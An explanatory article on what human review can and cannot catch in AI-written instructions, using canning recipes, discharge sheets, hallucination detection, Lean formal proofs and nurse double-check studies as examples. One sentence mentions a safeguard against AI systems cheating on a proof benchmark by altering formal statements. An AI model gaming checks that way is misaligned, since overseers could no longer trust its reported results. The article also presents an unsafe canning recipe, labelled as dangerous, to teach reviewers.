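# What Human Review Can Catch in AI-Generated Instructions

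## Instructions written by AI and the two ways to check them

An instruction is a text that gives a person or machine steps or rules for reaching a goal. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many kinds of instructions, including treatment advice, recipes, repair steps, work plans and the rule files that guide software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Often a person reviews the text before anyone acts on it and decides whether to release it as it stands, correct it or hold it back.

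Checking AI-written instructions has different stakes from checking other AI output because someone will follow the instructions. An error in a summary of a hospital stay misinforms the reader, but the same error in the patient's take-home instructions may lead the patient to take the wrong dose, and the patient would have difficulty noticing the mistake.

A reviewer can check an instruction in broadly two ways. The first is to compare parts of the text with each other, or the whole text with another document. The second is to ask what would happen if somebody followed the instruction. Comparing text takes little knowledge of the subject, but it can miss dangerous instructions.

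### Where AI-written instructions turn up

Doctors spend a lot of time writing hospital discharge sheets, so the sheets are an obvious candidate for automation. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral NeMo, an open model from 2024, to write the sheet from the doctor's summary of the stay. Most of the real sheets they examined covered the reason for admission, the main treatments, changes of medication with doses, follow-up appointments, and the warning signs that call for immediate help. They scored 3,621 generated sheets by how closely they resembled the ones doctors had written for the same patients. A version of the model trained and run with a detailed 587-word prompt scored far higher than one given 21 words. BLEU-4, which rewards shared runs of up to four words, rose from 0.81% to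 21.24%, and BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, rose from 78.92% to 87.05%. Both scores measure resemblance, so a sheet that matched the doctor's in everything except one dose would still score almost as high as an exact copy.

Small food companies use chatbots to write documents that govern how staff work, such as food-safety plans and standard operating procedures. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, a University of Idaho publication, Verburg-Hamlett (2026) had ChatGPT draft a supply-chain checklist, a pest-control program and an internal audit program. The drafts saved time but contained enough inaccuracies that Verburg-Hamlett still wants an expert to review them carefully.

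Diet plans for patients are a third use. The 2026 review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a test in which Ponzo and colleagues asked a panel of nutrition experts to judge plans that an earlier version of ChatGPT wrote for several chronic diseases. Agreement with clinical guidelines ranged from 55.5% for sarcopenia (loss of muscle) to 73.3% for non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Some of the advice for patients with several illnesses was contradictory or inappropriate.

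Recipes reach far more people and usually have no reviewer except the cook. In *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, Tangermann relayed complaints that 22 independent food creators made to Bloomberg before Thanksgiving 2025 that AI recipes were hurting their businesses and misleading cooks. The creators compete with those recipes, so they are not neutral. But university food educators, who have less to lose, have raised a similar worry about preserving food at home. In its *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* (2026), OSU Extension, Oklahoma State University's advisory service, advises readers to use research-based recipes instead of tempting AI-generated ones, because even a small change in ingredients, acidity, processing time or jar size can affect safety.

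### Three checks and what each one uses

A reviewer can compare words with words in two ways. One is a *consistency check*, which tests whether the parts of an instruction agree with one another, using nothing outside the text. Suppose the medication list on a discharge sheet has the patient taking a blood thinner twice a day, but the closing paragraph has it once a day. Any attentive reader can find the contradiction without knowing what a blood thinner does. It proves that at least one of the two lines is wrong, but not which one.

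In a *cross-check*, the reviewer compares the instruction with a given record, such as an order, a source document or a specification, without asking whether that record is right. For example, the reviewer checks a discharge sheet against the doctor's order for differences in drug, dose and timing. This method requires a second document and cannot catch errors in it. If the doctor ordered the wrong dose and the model copied it accurately, the sheet passes.

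*Substantive evaluation* is a judgment of whether following the instruction would reach the goal safely in the real situation. The reviewer asks whether twice a day is right for this patient, given their kidney function and the other tablets they take. The answer depends on medical knowledge and facts about the patient that may not be on the sheet. The reviewer may well open the same guideline that a colleague used for a cross-check. But after the colleague has confirmed that the texts match, the reviewer still has to judge whether the guideline is sound and fits the case.

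The percentages in the diet-plan test are cross-check results, since they measure agreement with a guideline. A consistency check can find contradictory advice. Inappropriate advice is harder to find, because somebody has to know what would have been appropriate for a patient with that combination of illnesses. The likeness scores for the discharge sheets are also a loose, automatic cross-check, with the physician's sheet as the record.

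Errors come in two forms. An *error of commission* is something wrong in the text, such as an incorrect dose. An *omission* is something needed that the text leaves out, such as the sign that should send the patient back to hospital. Nothing in the text draws a reader's attention to an omission.

### A recipe for canning green beans

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep green beans from the garden over the winter. The chatbot tells them to wash and trim the beans, pack them into clean jars, cover them with boiling water and close the lids. It then tells them to stand the jars in a large open pot, with water over the tops, and boil them for three hours. The last steps are to let the jars cool, check that each lid has sealed, and keep the jars in a cupboard. This recipe is an invented example. Anyone who follows it risks botulism, a paralytic illness that can stop a person's breathing,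 even though its steps come in a sensible order and include a check at the end.

The reason is a bacterium, *Clostridium botulinum*. FSIS's *Clostridium botulinum & Botulism*, a page from the food safety agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), uses green beans as its example. The bacterium is common in soil and often sits on vegetables as spores, dormant cells with a hard protective coat. Boiling kills the active bacteria but not the spores. Canning also drives oxygen out of the jar, and the bacterium grows best with little oxygen. In a jar stored at room temperature, the spores can then become active bacteria and produce one of the most toxic substances known.

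The bacterium cannot grow below a pH of 4.6, so a boiling water bath is safe for most fruits and for pickles. Green beans are not acidic enough. They need 240 to 250°F to kill the spores, and a home cook can reach that temperature only under pressure. Water in an open pot stays at its boiling point, about 212°F at sea level, however long it boils. *Debunking canning myths* (2021), from West Virginia University's WVU Today, lists as a myth the belief that extra boiling makes green beans safe.

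Penn State Extension's *Let's Preserve Snap Beans* gives the proper times and pressures for canning snap beans. In a pressure canner, pint jars take 20 minutes and quart jars take 25. A canner with a dial gauge needs 11 pounds of pressure up to 2,000 feet above sea level, 12 pounds up to 4,000 feet and 13 pounds up to 6,000 feet. A canner with a weighted gauge needs 10 pounds up to 1,000 feet and 15 pounds above that. Altitude matters because a gauge measures pressure relative to the surrounding air. Where the air is thinner, the same reading means a lower temperature inside the canner.

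Nobody could work out these numbers by reading a recipe closely. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Home Canning Safety* explains that validating a recipe requires a heat penetration study to set the processing time, and that the mixture's thickness and the size of the pieces also affect safety. Even replacing one acid with another in an existing recipe takes months to years of laboratory research.

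The table shows what each check could catch in three versions of the bean recipe, using current USDA guidance as the record for the cross-check. In the first version, the jars boil in the open pot for three hours according to the steps, but two hours according to the summary at the top. The second version also uses the open pot, but the time is three hours throughout. The third uses a pressure canner, with pint jars at 11 pounds on a dial gauge for 20 minutes, and leaves out any adjustment for altitude.

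| Version of the recipe | Consistency check | Cross-check against USDA guidance | Substantive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bath, two different boiling times | Catches the clash of times, misses the water bath | Catches the water bath | Catches the water bath |
| Water bath, same time throughout | Catches nothing | Catches the water bath | Catches the water bath |
| Pressure canner, no altitude adjustment | Catches nothing | Catches the gap if the reviewer looks for what the guidance has and the recipe lacks | Catches the gap if the reviewer asks where the cook lives |

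A conscientious reviewer who notices the recipe's two boiling times could change "two hours" to "three hours" and move on. The recipe would then be consistent but still dangerous, because no boiling time is safe for green beans. The correction may even make it worse, since the contradiction is the one thing that might make a cook stop and check.

Every statement in the recipe without altitudes is correct for a kitchen near sea level. But a cook in Denver, at roughly 5,280 feet, needs 13 pounds of pressure and would under-heat the beans at 11. The harm from the omission depends on where the reader cooks, and a reviewer who thinks only about the text has no reason to ask about that.

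The cross-check column looks reassuring because of the record chosen for comparison. *Home-Canned Foods*, public advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns home canners against using any recipe that doesn't follow the USDA guide, even one from trusted friends or family. A reviewer who compares the AI recipe with a grandmother's notebook, or with the user's request to the chatbot, may find perfect agreement even if the recipe doesn't follow the USDA guide.

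A botulism outbreak shows how this goes wrong, though it involved no AI. *Botulism Outbreak Associated with Home-Canned Peas* (Bergeron, Latash and colleagues, 2019) describes a novice canner in New York whose family freezer had broken down in 2018. To save some frozen peas, she followed a boiling-water recipe for peach preserves but replaced the peaches with vegetables. A line-by-line comparison with the recipe would have shown only that substitution, which made the process unsafe. She was right to check the seals afterwards, and when she found that one jar of peas had failed to seal, she covered it and put it in the refrigerator. USDA guidance lets people eat food from a single unsealed jar within several days, but only if the jar was first processed correctly, and hers was not. Three women in the family ate the peas in a potato salad. Doctors had to intubate all three, who survived after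 34 to 54 days in intensive care.

A reviewer who tries the recipe learns very little about this hazard. Leaking, bulging or a bad smell can be signs of a contaminated jar, but CDC warns that nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin itself, and that even a small taste of food containing it can be deadly. One good jar also doesn't show that the others are safe. When laboratories tested other vegetables that the New York woman had canned in the same batch, they found no toxin.

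Illness can also take days to appear. In *Large Outbreak of Botulism Associated with a Church Potluck Meal*, McCarty, Angelo and colleagues (2015) traced an outbreak in Ohio to a potato salad made with home-canned potatoes. The person who made it reported using a boiling water canner. Of the 77 people who ate at the meal, 29 had confirmed or probable botulism and one died. Symptoms began a median of two days after the meal, and as late as the sixth day for some.

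The potatoes went into that salad straight from the jar, unheated. Boiling for ten minutes, or longer at altitude, destroys the toxin, and both FSIS and CDC advise it as a further precaution for low-acid home-canned food. A tester who happened to boil the beans from a toxic jar could therefore stay well and report that the recipe works. A later cook who followed the same recipe but put the beans straight into a salad could be poisoned.

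## What internal consistency can reveal

A correct instruction can't contradict itself, so a discharge sheet that lists two different frequencies for one tablet must contain an error. A reviewer who finds the same frequency throughout learns much less, because a sheet can repeat the same error each time.

The proof of error works only if every correct instruction would satisfy the relation that the reviewer tests. Some relations only seem compulsory. Suppose a recipe lists 200 grams of sugar but the dough takes only 150. The rest is for the last step, which tells the cook to sprinkle sugar over the tray without giving an amount. A reviewer who rejected the recipe over the missing 50 grams would raise a *false alarm*, meaning that they would mark a sound instruction, or a sound part of one, as wrong.

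A real inconsistency can also be harmless. A recipe that sets the oven to 180°C in one line and 185°C in another contains an error, but the cake will be fine at either temperature.

### Faults a reader can find without expert knowledge

Consistency checks can catch at least five kinds of fault. The examples here are invented.

- Two statements contradict each other. A wound-care sheet tells the patient to keep the dressing dry for 48 hours, then to shower without a cover the next morning.
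- The arithmetic or the units don't work. A medication sheet calls for three tablets a day for seven days from a single pack of 20, which is one tablet short. A recipe sets the oven to "180°C (250°F)", although 180°C is 356°F.
- A step refers to something that isn't there. A repair guide with eight steps ends with "repeat step 9".
- The order is impossible. A plan for moving customer records has a software agent delete the old database in step 3 and copy the records out of it in step 5.
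- The steps use something that the list of materials leaves out. A cake recipe has the cook fold in two beaten eggs, but there are no eggs among the ingredients.

Strictly speaking, a consistency check uses only the text, but in practice every reader also relies on some outside knowledge. The oven example requires a conversion formula, and the database example requires knowing that data cannot be copied after an agent has deleted it. Almost any adult knows such things or can look them up in seconds, so the strict definition causes few problems in these cases. But the boundary between checking consistency and applying outside knowledge is not always clear. "Take paracetamol for the pain" and "take acetaminophen for the fever" look like advice about two medicines. A pharmacist knows that they are two names for one drug, and that a patient who follows both lines may take a double dose.

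A reader can catch the missing eggs only because the steps mention them. If the steps had left them out too, the recipe would be internally consistent.

### Why the check depends on repetition

All five faults involve two parts of the text that bear on the same fact, which engineers call redundancy. A value that appears only once can't be inconsistent with another statement of it. If a sheet gives a dose only once, as 50 milligrams, changing it to 500 doesn't make the sheet any less consistent.

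Repetition helps only if the two values could have come out differently. Weighing a patient twice tests the first reading, but copying that reading onto another form tests only whether it was copied correctly. Repetition in AI-written instructions is often like copying. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so a wrong dose in the first paragraph is likely to reappear in the summary, just as the dangerous bean recipe could give three hours of boiling throughout.

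Checking the arithmetic can reveal some wrong numbers. Suppose a dosing sheet gives 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a weight of 70 kilograms and a dose of 700 milligrams. If only one of these numbers is wrong, a reader who checks the multiplication will notice. But if the correct figure for that drug is 1 milligram per kilogram, the multiplication still works and the patient takes ten times the correct dose.

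Writers can add redundancy on purpose. For example, a bread recipe that gives the weight of the finished dough lets the cook notice a misprinted quantity of flour. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it mainly protects against typing and copying errors. If a model calculated the weight of the dough from the wrong quantity of flour, the two figures will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

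### What a pass is worth

Three numbers determine how far a pass should reassure anyone. Let p be the share of instructions that are harmful before the review. The *detection rate*, s, is here the share of the harmful instructions that the reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the sound instructions that the reviewer marks as wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the share of harmful instructions among those that pass:

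P(harmful given pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the harmful instructions that get through. The bottom is everything that gets through, harmful and sound together.

Take 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are harmful, so that p is 5%. Suppose that 10 of the 50 contain an inconsistency and the other 40 are internally consistent. A reviewer who checks only for consistency finds nine of the 10 inconsistent ones (90%) and none of the 40 consistent ones, so the detection rate is 9 out of 50, or 18%. With no false alarms, 991 instructions pass, of which 41 (about 4.1%) are harmful. The table compares this reviewer with some others. All the figures are illustrative.

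| What the reviewer does | Harmful instructions found | Harmful instructions that pass | Sound instructions that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 0 | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Finds 90% of the inconsistent ones | 9 | 41 | 950 | 4.1% |
| Finds all of the inconsistent ones | 10 | 40 | 950 | 4.0% |
| Finds 90% of the inconsistent ones, but also rejects 18% of sound instructions | 9 | 41 | 779 | 5.0% |
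| Finds 90% of the inconsistent ones and 60% of the consistent ones | 33 | 17 | 950 | 1.8% |

A flawless proofreader hardly does better than a good one, because 40 of the harmful instructions are internally consistent. Checking for contradictions therefore can't reduce the risk below about 4%. A reviewer who also judges the content, and finds 60% of those 40, lowers the risk to 1.8% but still misses 16 of them.

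False alarms waste the reviewer's time and also make a pass less informative. Before the review, the odds that an instruction is harmful are 50 to 950. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the share of harmful instructions the reviewer rejects and f is the share of sound ones. If the reviewer rejects both at the same rate, this factor is one, and the released instructions have the same mix of harmful and sound as the original set.

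The calculation also assumes that the reviewer holds back a flagged instruction or fixes what made it harmful. A reviewer who only makes the two values match, as could easily happen with the bean recipe, may still release all 50 harmful instructions.

This estimate depends on the split between 10 and 40, which is made up. If 40 of the 50 harmful instructions contained an inconsistency instead of 10, the same reader who catches 90% of inconsistencies would lower the risk to about 1.5%, and checking for consistency would look well worth the time. The real split presumably depends on where the errors come from. Accidental slips often leave traces elsewhere in the text, which mistaken beliefs usually don't. People have worked out in some detail what a few kinds of consistency check can catch, and their findings give a better idea of what to expect.

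### Averages that cannot exist

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised one of the simplest consistency checks for psychology papers. *The GRIM Test* describes a check on averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. The check needs only the average and the number of people who answered, which most papers report.

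Suppose a paper reports an average of 5.19 from 28 people who each gave one whole-number rating. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 divided by 28 gives 5.18 after rounding, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains an error. The average or the number of people may be wrong, or somebody may have skipped the question without the paper mentioning it. The test can't distinguish a typing error from invented data.

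Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles in leading journals, but only 71 reported numbers it could check. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. The test requires a pocket calculator but no knowledge of psychology, yet it found impossible numbers that editors and reviewers had presumably missed in ordinary reading.

The test's limits are also easy to calculate. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped ending has a 28% chance of passing. The test can't detect 6.18 typed instead of 5.18, because 28 people could have produced either average. With 100 or more people, the possible averages are so close together that every two-decimal value can occur, so the test no longer works. It also can't show whether the participants understood the question.

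The GRIM test is suited to catching clerical errors in small samples, and some instructions can be checked in a similar way. Tablets can be taken only whole or, at best, in halves, so a sheet that calls for exactly 75 milligrams a day from 20-milligram tablets contains an error, whatever the drug is.

### Asking the model again

If an AI-written text has no redundancy, a reviewer can create some by having the model answer the same question several times. This stretches the definition of a consistency check a little, since the reviewer is comparing several texts from one model, but it still needs no outside knowledge.

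The best-known version comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It aims to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

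The method first samples several answers to one question, ten in the main experiments. A language model or a smaller specialised program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The simplest version multiplies each group's share of the answers by the logarithm of that share, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Using natural logarithms, the result is zero if all ten answers fall in one group, about 0.67 if they split six to four, and about 2.3 if all ten differ in meaning.

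If all ten sotorasib answers had named G12D, the entropy would also be zero. The method would then rate the wrong answer as safe.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life science and simple mathematics, using models that are now several generations old, including LLaMA 2. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy, meaning less certainty, than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for a measure based only on wording. The program calculated semantic entropy without access to the correct answers.

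Instructions are longer than trivia answers, and a second attempt at a long text may cover different points in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and they measured how well the new answers matched the claim. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. A reviewer could check the steps of a repair guide the same way, asking "What torque does this bolt need?" several times and comparing the replies.

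According to the paper, the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic" about something bad.

Later work has measured that weakness. *Too consistent to detect*, a study from the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing, sampled fifteen answers per question and identified the cases where all fifteen agreed and were wrong. According to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.882 on errors that varied between samples and 0.461 on errors that did not, where a score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. This makes sense because an error that never varies has the lowest possible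 entropy, while right answers sometimes vary a little and so look more suspicious. These consistent errors stayed level or became more common as models got larger.

Agreement between samples carries some information. The same summary describes a 2026 audit by Ding, who drew 265,000 samples, 50 per question, and found a weak to moderate correlation (0.20 to 0.59, depending on the case) between how consistent a model's answers were and whether its majority answer was right. But GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers matched. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that when models reason at length before answering, their errors become more consistent. If that holds generally, repeated sampling may be getting less useful as a safety check on newer models, although it would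 still catch the arbitrary errors that remain.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for differences in benchmark scores. This correlation from one case study doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of safety when choosing a model to write treatment advice.

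*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes comparing answers from different models to catch mistakes that a single model repeats. A second model may not make the same mistake because its training was different, so its answer is a better test than another answer from the first. But models learn from much of the same text, so if enough web pages recommend boiling green beans for three hours, several models may well give the same advice.

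### Proof checkers and what a statement means

Mathematics has some of the strictest consistency checks. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. An accepted proof proves the formal statement as written in Lean.

But a person or model has to produce the formal statement by translating a question from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation preserves the meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 such statements and calls a faulty translation a misformalization. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. In 140 cases, the translator had misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition.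 In another 103, the translator had overlooked how Lean treats some ordinary object. For example, whole-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0.

One of these errors shows how a valid proof can be worthless. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that every coefficient must be odd. But Lean also gives a polynomial a coefficient for each power above its highest term, and those are all zero, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been true only because there were none, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it.

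The maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements that people had already reviewed and found 14 that did not match their source, which they regard as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 were small shifts that left the problem at least as hard, and four could not be proved as written. Only three made the claim weaker, which is the kind of error that leads to a false success. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from conjectures about number sequences, gives more encouraging evidence. A human reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had settled and found no misformalizations, although the paper notes that some probably remain among the conjectures in the benchmark.

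Erdős problem 124 is a well-documented case of a statement differing from what its author meant. The problem, a question about sums of powers, is one of more than a thousand that Paul Erdős left and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev of the company Harmonic ran its proving system, Aristotle, on the problem, and it produced a Lean proof within hours. In the Lean community's discussion, archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm that the statement was correct.

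Bloom answered a couple of hours later. The proof was correct, and it settled a question that Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version was in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one was in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but noted some weak evidence against this, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said more firmly that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

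Separately, the Lean translation from the DeepMind collection at first contained an unintended extra condition. Aristotle's proof never used this condition, so the formal proof was fine. The real doubt concerned a sentence that Erdős wrote in 1997, and no proof checker could have raised that doubt.

A larger test suggests that Problem 124 was not an isolated case. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language, not in Lean. Human mathematicians graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as intended. The remaining 50 correctly solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, often a trivial one.

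Most of the misunderstandings came from definitions. Bloom's website explains how it uses certain technical terms, but Aletheia hadn't received those explanations and often chose another legitimate meaning. The error in Problem 75 began in a paper by Erdős. The website had copied the paper's flawed formulation accurately, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Feng and colleagues write that the longest and most arduous part of the project was determining whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

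These proportions shouldn't be applied to discharge sheets or recipes. Few people had looked closely at many of the open problems on Bloom's list, and a problem with a faulty statement is often easy to solve, so faulty problems are likely to be over-represented among the successes. But the same kind of mistake can occur in other work. For example, a reviewer can confirm that every step of an AI-written work plan follows from its stated goal, even when that goal is a misreading of what the client asked for.

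Mathematicians have found some ways to narrow the gap, mostly by adding redundancy or a person. The DeepMind collection includes 2,144 test statements, which are small facts that should follow if a definition is right. If a program disproves an easy special case, the definition is probably wrong. Stating the same idea in more than one way makes this consistency check on meaning possible.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave AI systems 68 open conjectures in Lean and used a program called Comparator to guard against cheating. Comparator checks the proof and also cross-checks its statement against a trusted copy, accepting the proof only if the two statements are identical. It can't show that the trusted copy is right. Bloom read each of the 18 statements that a model had translated for the benchmark and judged whether it was faithful to the original problem.

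A successful formal proof check is strong evidence once somebody has correctly written the formal statement being checked. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the conjecture, so a formal proof that this statement was false could confirm the result.

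### Whether readers notice contradictions

Human readers sometimes miss a broken step that a Lean kernel would always reject. The 90% detection rate in the worked example was generous, for a reason unrelated to expertise.

In 1977 the psychologist Ellen Markman gave children in the first to third grades instructions for a card game and a magic trick, with something essential left out, to find out when they would realise that they couldn't follow them. The third graders noticed the problem sooner than the younger children. Many of the youngest seemed satisfied with the instructions until they had to repeat them or carry them out. Markman thought they had not gone through the steps in their minds while listening.

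Outright contradictions, like missing information, can be hard to notice. In *Realizing that you don't understand*, Markman (1979) gave children in the third to sixth grades texts that contradicted themselves, and the children often failed to notice. She could rule out several simple explanations, because the children remembered the information well when asked, could follow the logic, and weren't generally shy about questioning the experimenter. In further studies, she had children repeat the sentences so that both halves of the contradiction were fresh in their minds, or warned them that there was a problem.

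Markman concluded that to notice an inconsistency, a reader has to store both pieces of information, draw any inferences needed to connect them, recall them together and compare them. The children could do all of this but did not do it spontaneously.

Adults are better at spotting contradictions, but perhaps by less than they think. In 1982, Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein reported an experiment on "the illusion of knowing". Adults read short expository texts that contained contradictions and rated how well they had understood them. Although they knew to look for contradictions, they missed many, and often rated their understanding as high for texts in which they had missed one.

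None of these people were professional reviewers, and none of the texts came from an AI system, so the studies don't give a detection rate for the formula. They do show that readers' belief that they have understood a text is poor evidence that it makes sense. If the reviewer in the worked example found only half of the ten inconsistent instructions, a pass would lower the risk only from 5% to about 4.5%.

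Markman's account also suggests that a written list might help, because much of the difficulty lies in holding two distant sentences in mind at once. A reviewer who copies every dose, time and temperature from an instruction into one list, with the step each came from, can compare them without relying on memory.

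## Which errors reviewers catch

The worked example used invented detection rates, 90% for inconsistent instructions and 60% for consistent ones. Real rates are harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary text contains. A reviewer who finds four errors in a discharge sheet may have found all of them or only a tenth.

Researchers usually get round this by planting errors in a text that seems sound. They change a dose or delete a warning, record each change, and give the text to reviewers who don't know where the changes are. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewers find. Most of the tests below used drug orders, research papers or medical reports, so their rates apply only loosely to AI-written instructions.

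### What a fair test has to count

A reviewer who marks every line as wrong will find every planted error. A test therefore needs correct texts among the flawed ones, so that researchers can also count false alarms.

A reviewer's reason for rejecting a text also matters. Someone who holds back the green-bean recipe because it doesn't mention salt has prevented a possible case of botulism by luck, and will release the next water-bath recipe that does mention salt. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of AI supervision have mostly measured whether a judge accepts or rejects an answer, and far less often whether the judge found the real flaw. The paper introduces five collections of long answers, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have either confirmed that each answer is sound or marked the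 specific error.

Detection rates also have to be reported separately for each kind of error. A reviewer who finds 90% of mismatched numbers but only 10% of unsuitable treatments would score 82% on a test where nine in ten planted errors are mismatches and the rest are unsuitable treatments, but 18% if those proportions were reversed. An overall rate therefore depends on the researcher's choice of errors as much as on the reviewer's ability.

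Researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and a planted error may stand out more than a real one. They can collect real errors instead, but then the answer key may be incomplete.

### Comparing labels and judging orders

Hospitals have tested error detection more than most workplaces because nurses routinely check each other's work before giving dangerous drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites a 2010 simulation in which ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit worked in a mock clinic, with actors as patients and frequent interruptions. Each nurse checked 14 infusion pumps that a colleague had programmed, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one. The researchers had planted four kinds of error.

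| Planted error | What the nurse had to compare | Found with old checklist | Found with new checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | Pump screen and drug label | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | Drug label and patient's armband | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label differs from order | Drug label and doctor's order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | Order and the nurse's own knowledge of the treatment and patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

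The first three rows are cross-checks, and the last is a substantive evaluation. Pooling all the errors would give 51% for the old checklist and 58% for the new one, and readers couldn't tell from either figure that the nurses never caught an unsuitable order.

The large improvement in the second row came from a small change to the form. The old form told nurses at the top to compare the label with the armband, but they often didn't. The new form made this a separate item and named the details to compare. It also included a general reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but this had no effect. ISMP advises naming the exact elements that the checker should compare.

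The checklist gave the chemotherapy nurses precise prompts for the mechanical comparisons but only a vague one for the clinical judgment, so the zeros may reflect the vague prompt rather than an inability to judge an order. The nurses may also have assumed that a doctor and a pharmacist had already considered the dose. A fairer test would have asked a specific question, such as whether the dose was within the protocol's range for a patient of this weight. That would turn part of the judgment into a check against the protocol, which may be the most practical way to help reviewers who have a protocol to consult.

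Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found a similar gap in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses check drugs. In some pairs one nurse checked, and in others both did. According to ISMP's figures, a single check caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and a double check caught it every time. When the order had the wrong dose for the patient's weight, a single check caught the error 9% of the time and a double check 33% of the time.

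ISMP also writes that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. The 95% comes from pharmacy studies in which people looked for errors in dispensing and in filling medication carts. If every error were like the sepsis dose, and checkers found a third of them, a 10% error rate would fall only to about 6.7%.

Reviewers often miss errors that a simple comparison would reveal. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff gave an opioid, 55% of participants identified a documented allergy and 55% identified a drug of the wrong strength or form. 60% noticed that the name on a wristband didn't match the electronic record, and 63% noticed an expired drug. In the randomised trial reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals had 640 chances to catch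 a planted error and did so 72.2% of the time. They caught 66.3% when checking alone and 77.7% when two nurses checked separately, although only the experienced nurses benefited from the second check.

### Planted and natural errors in research papers

Peer review resembles reviewing a long instruction more than a pump check does, because the reviewer reads many pages and has no single record to compare them with. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

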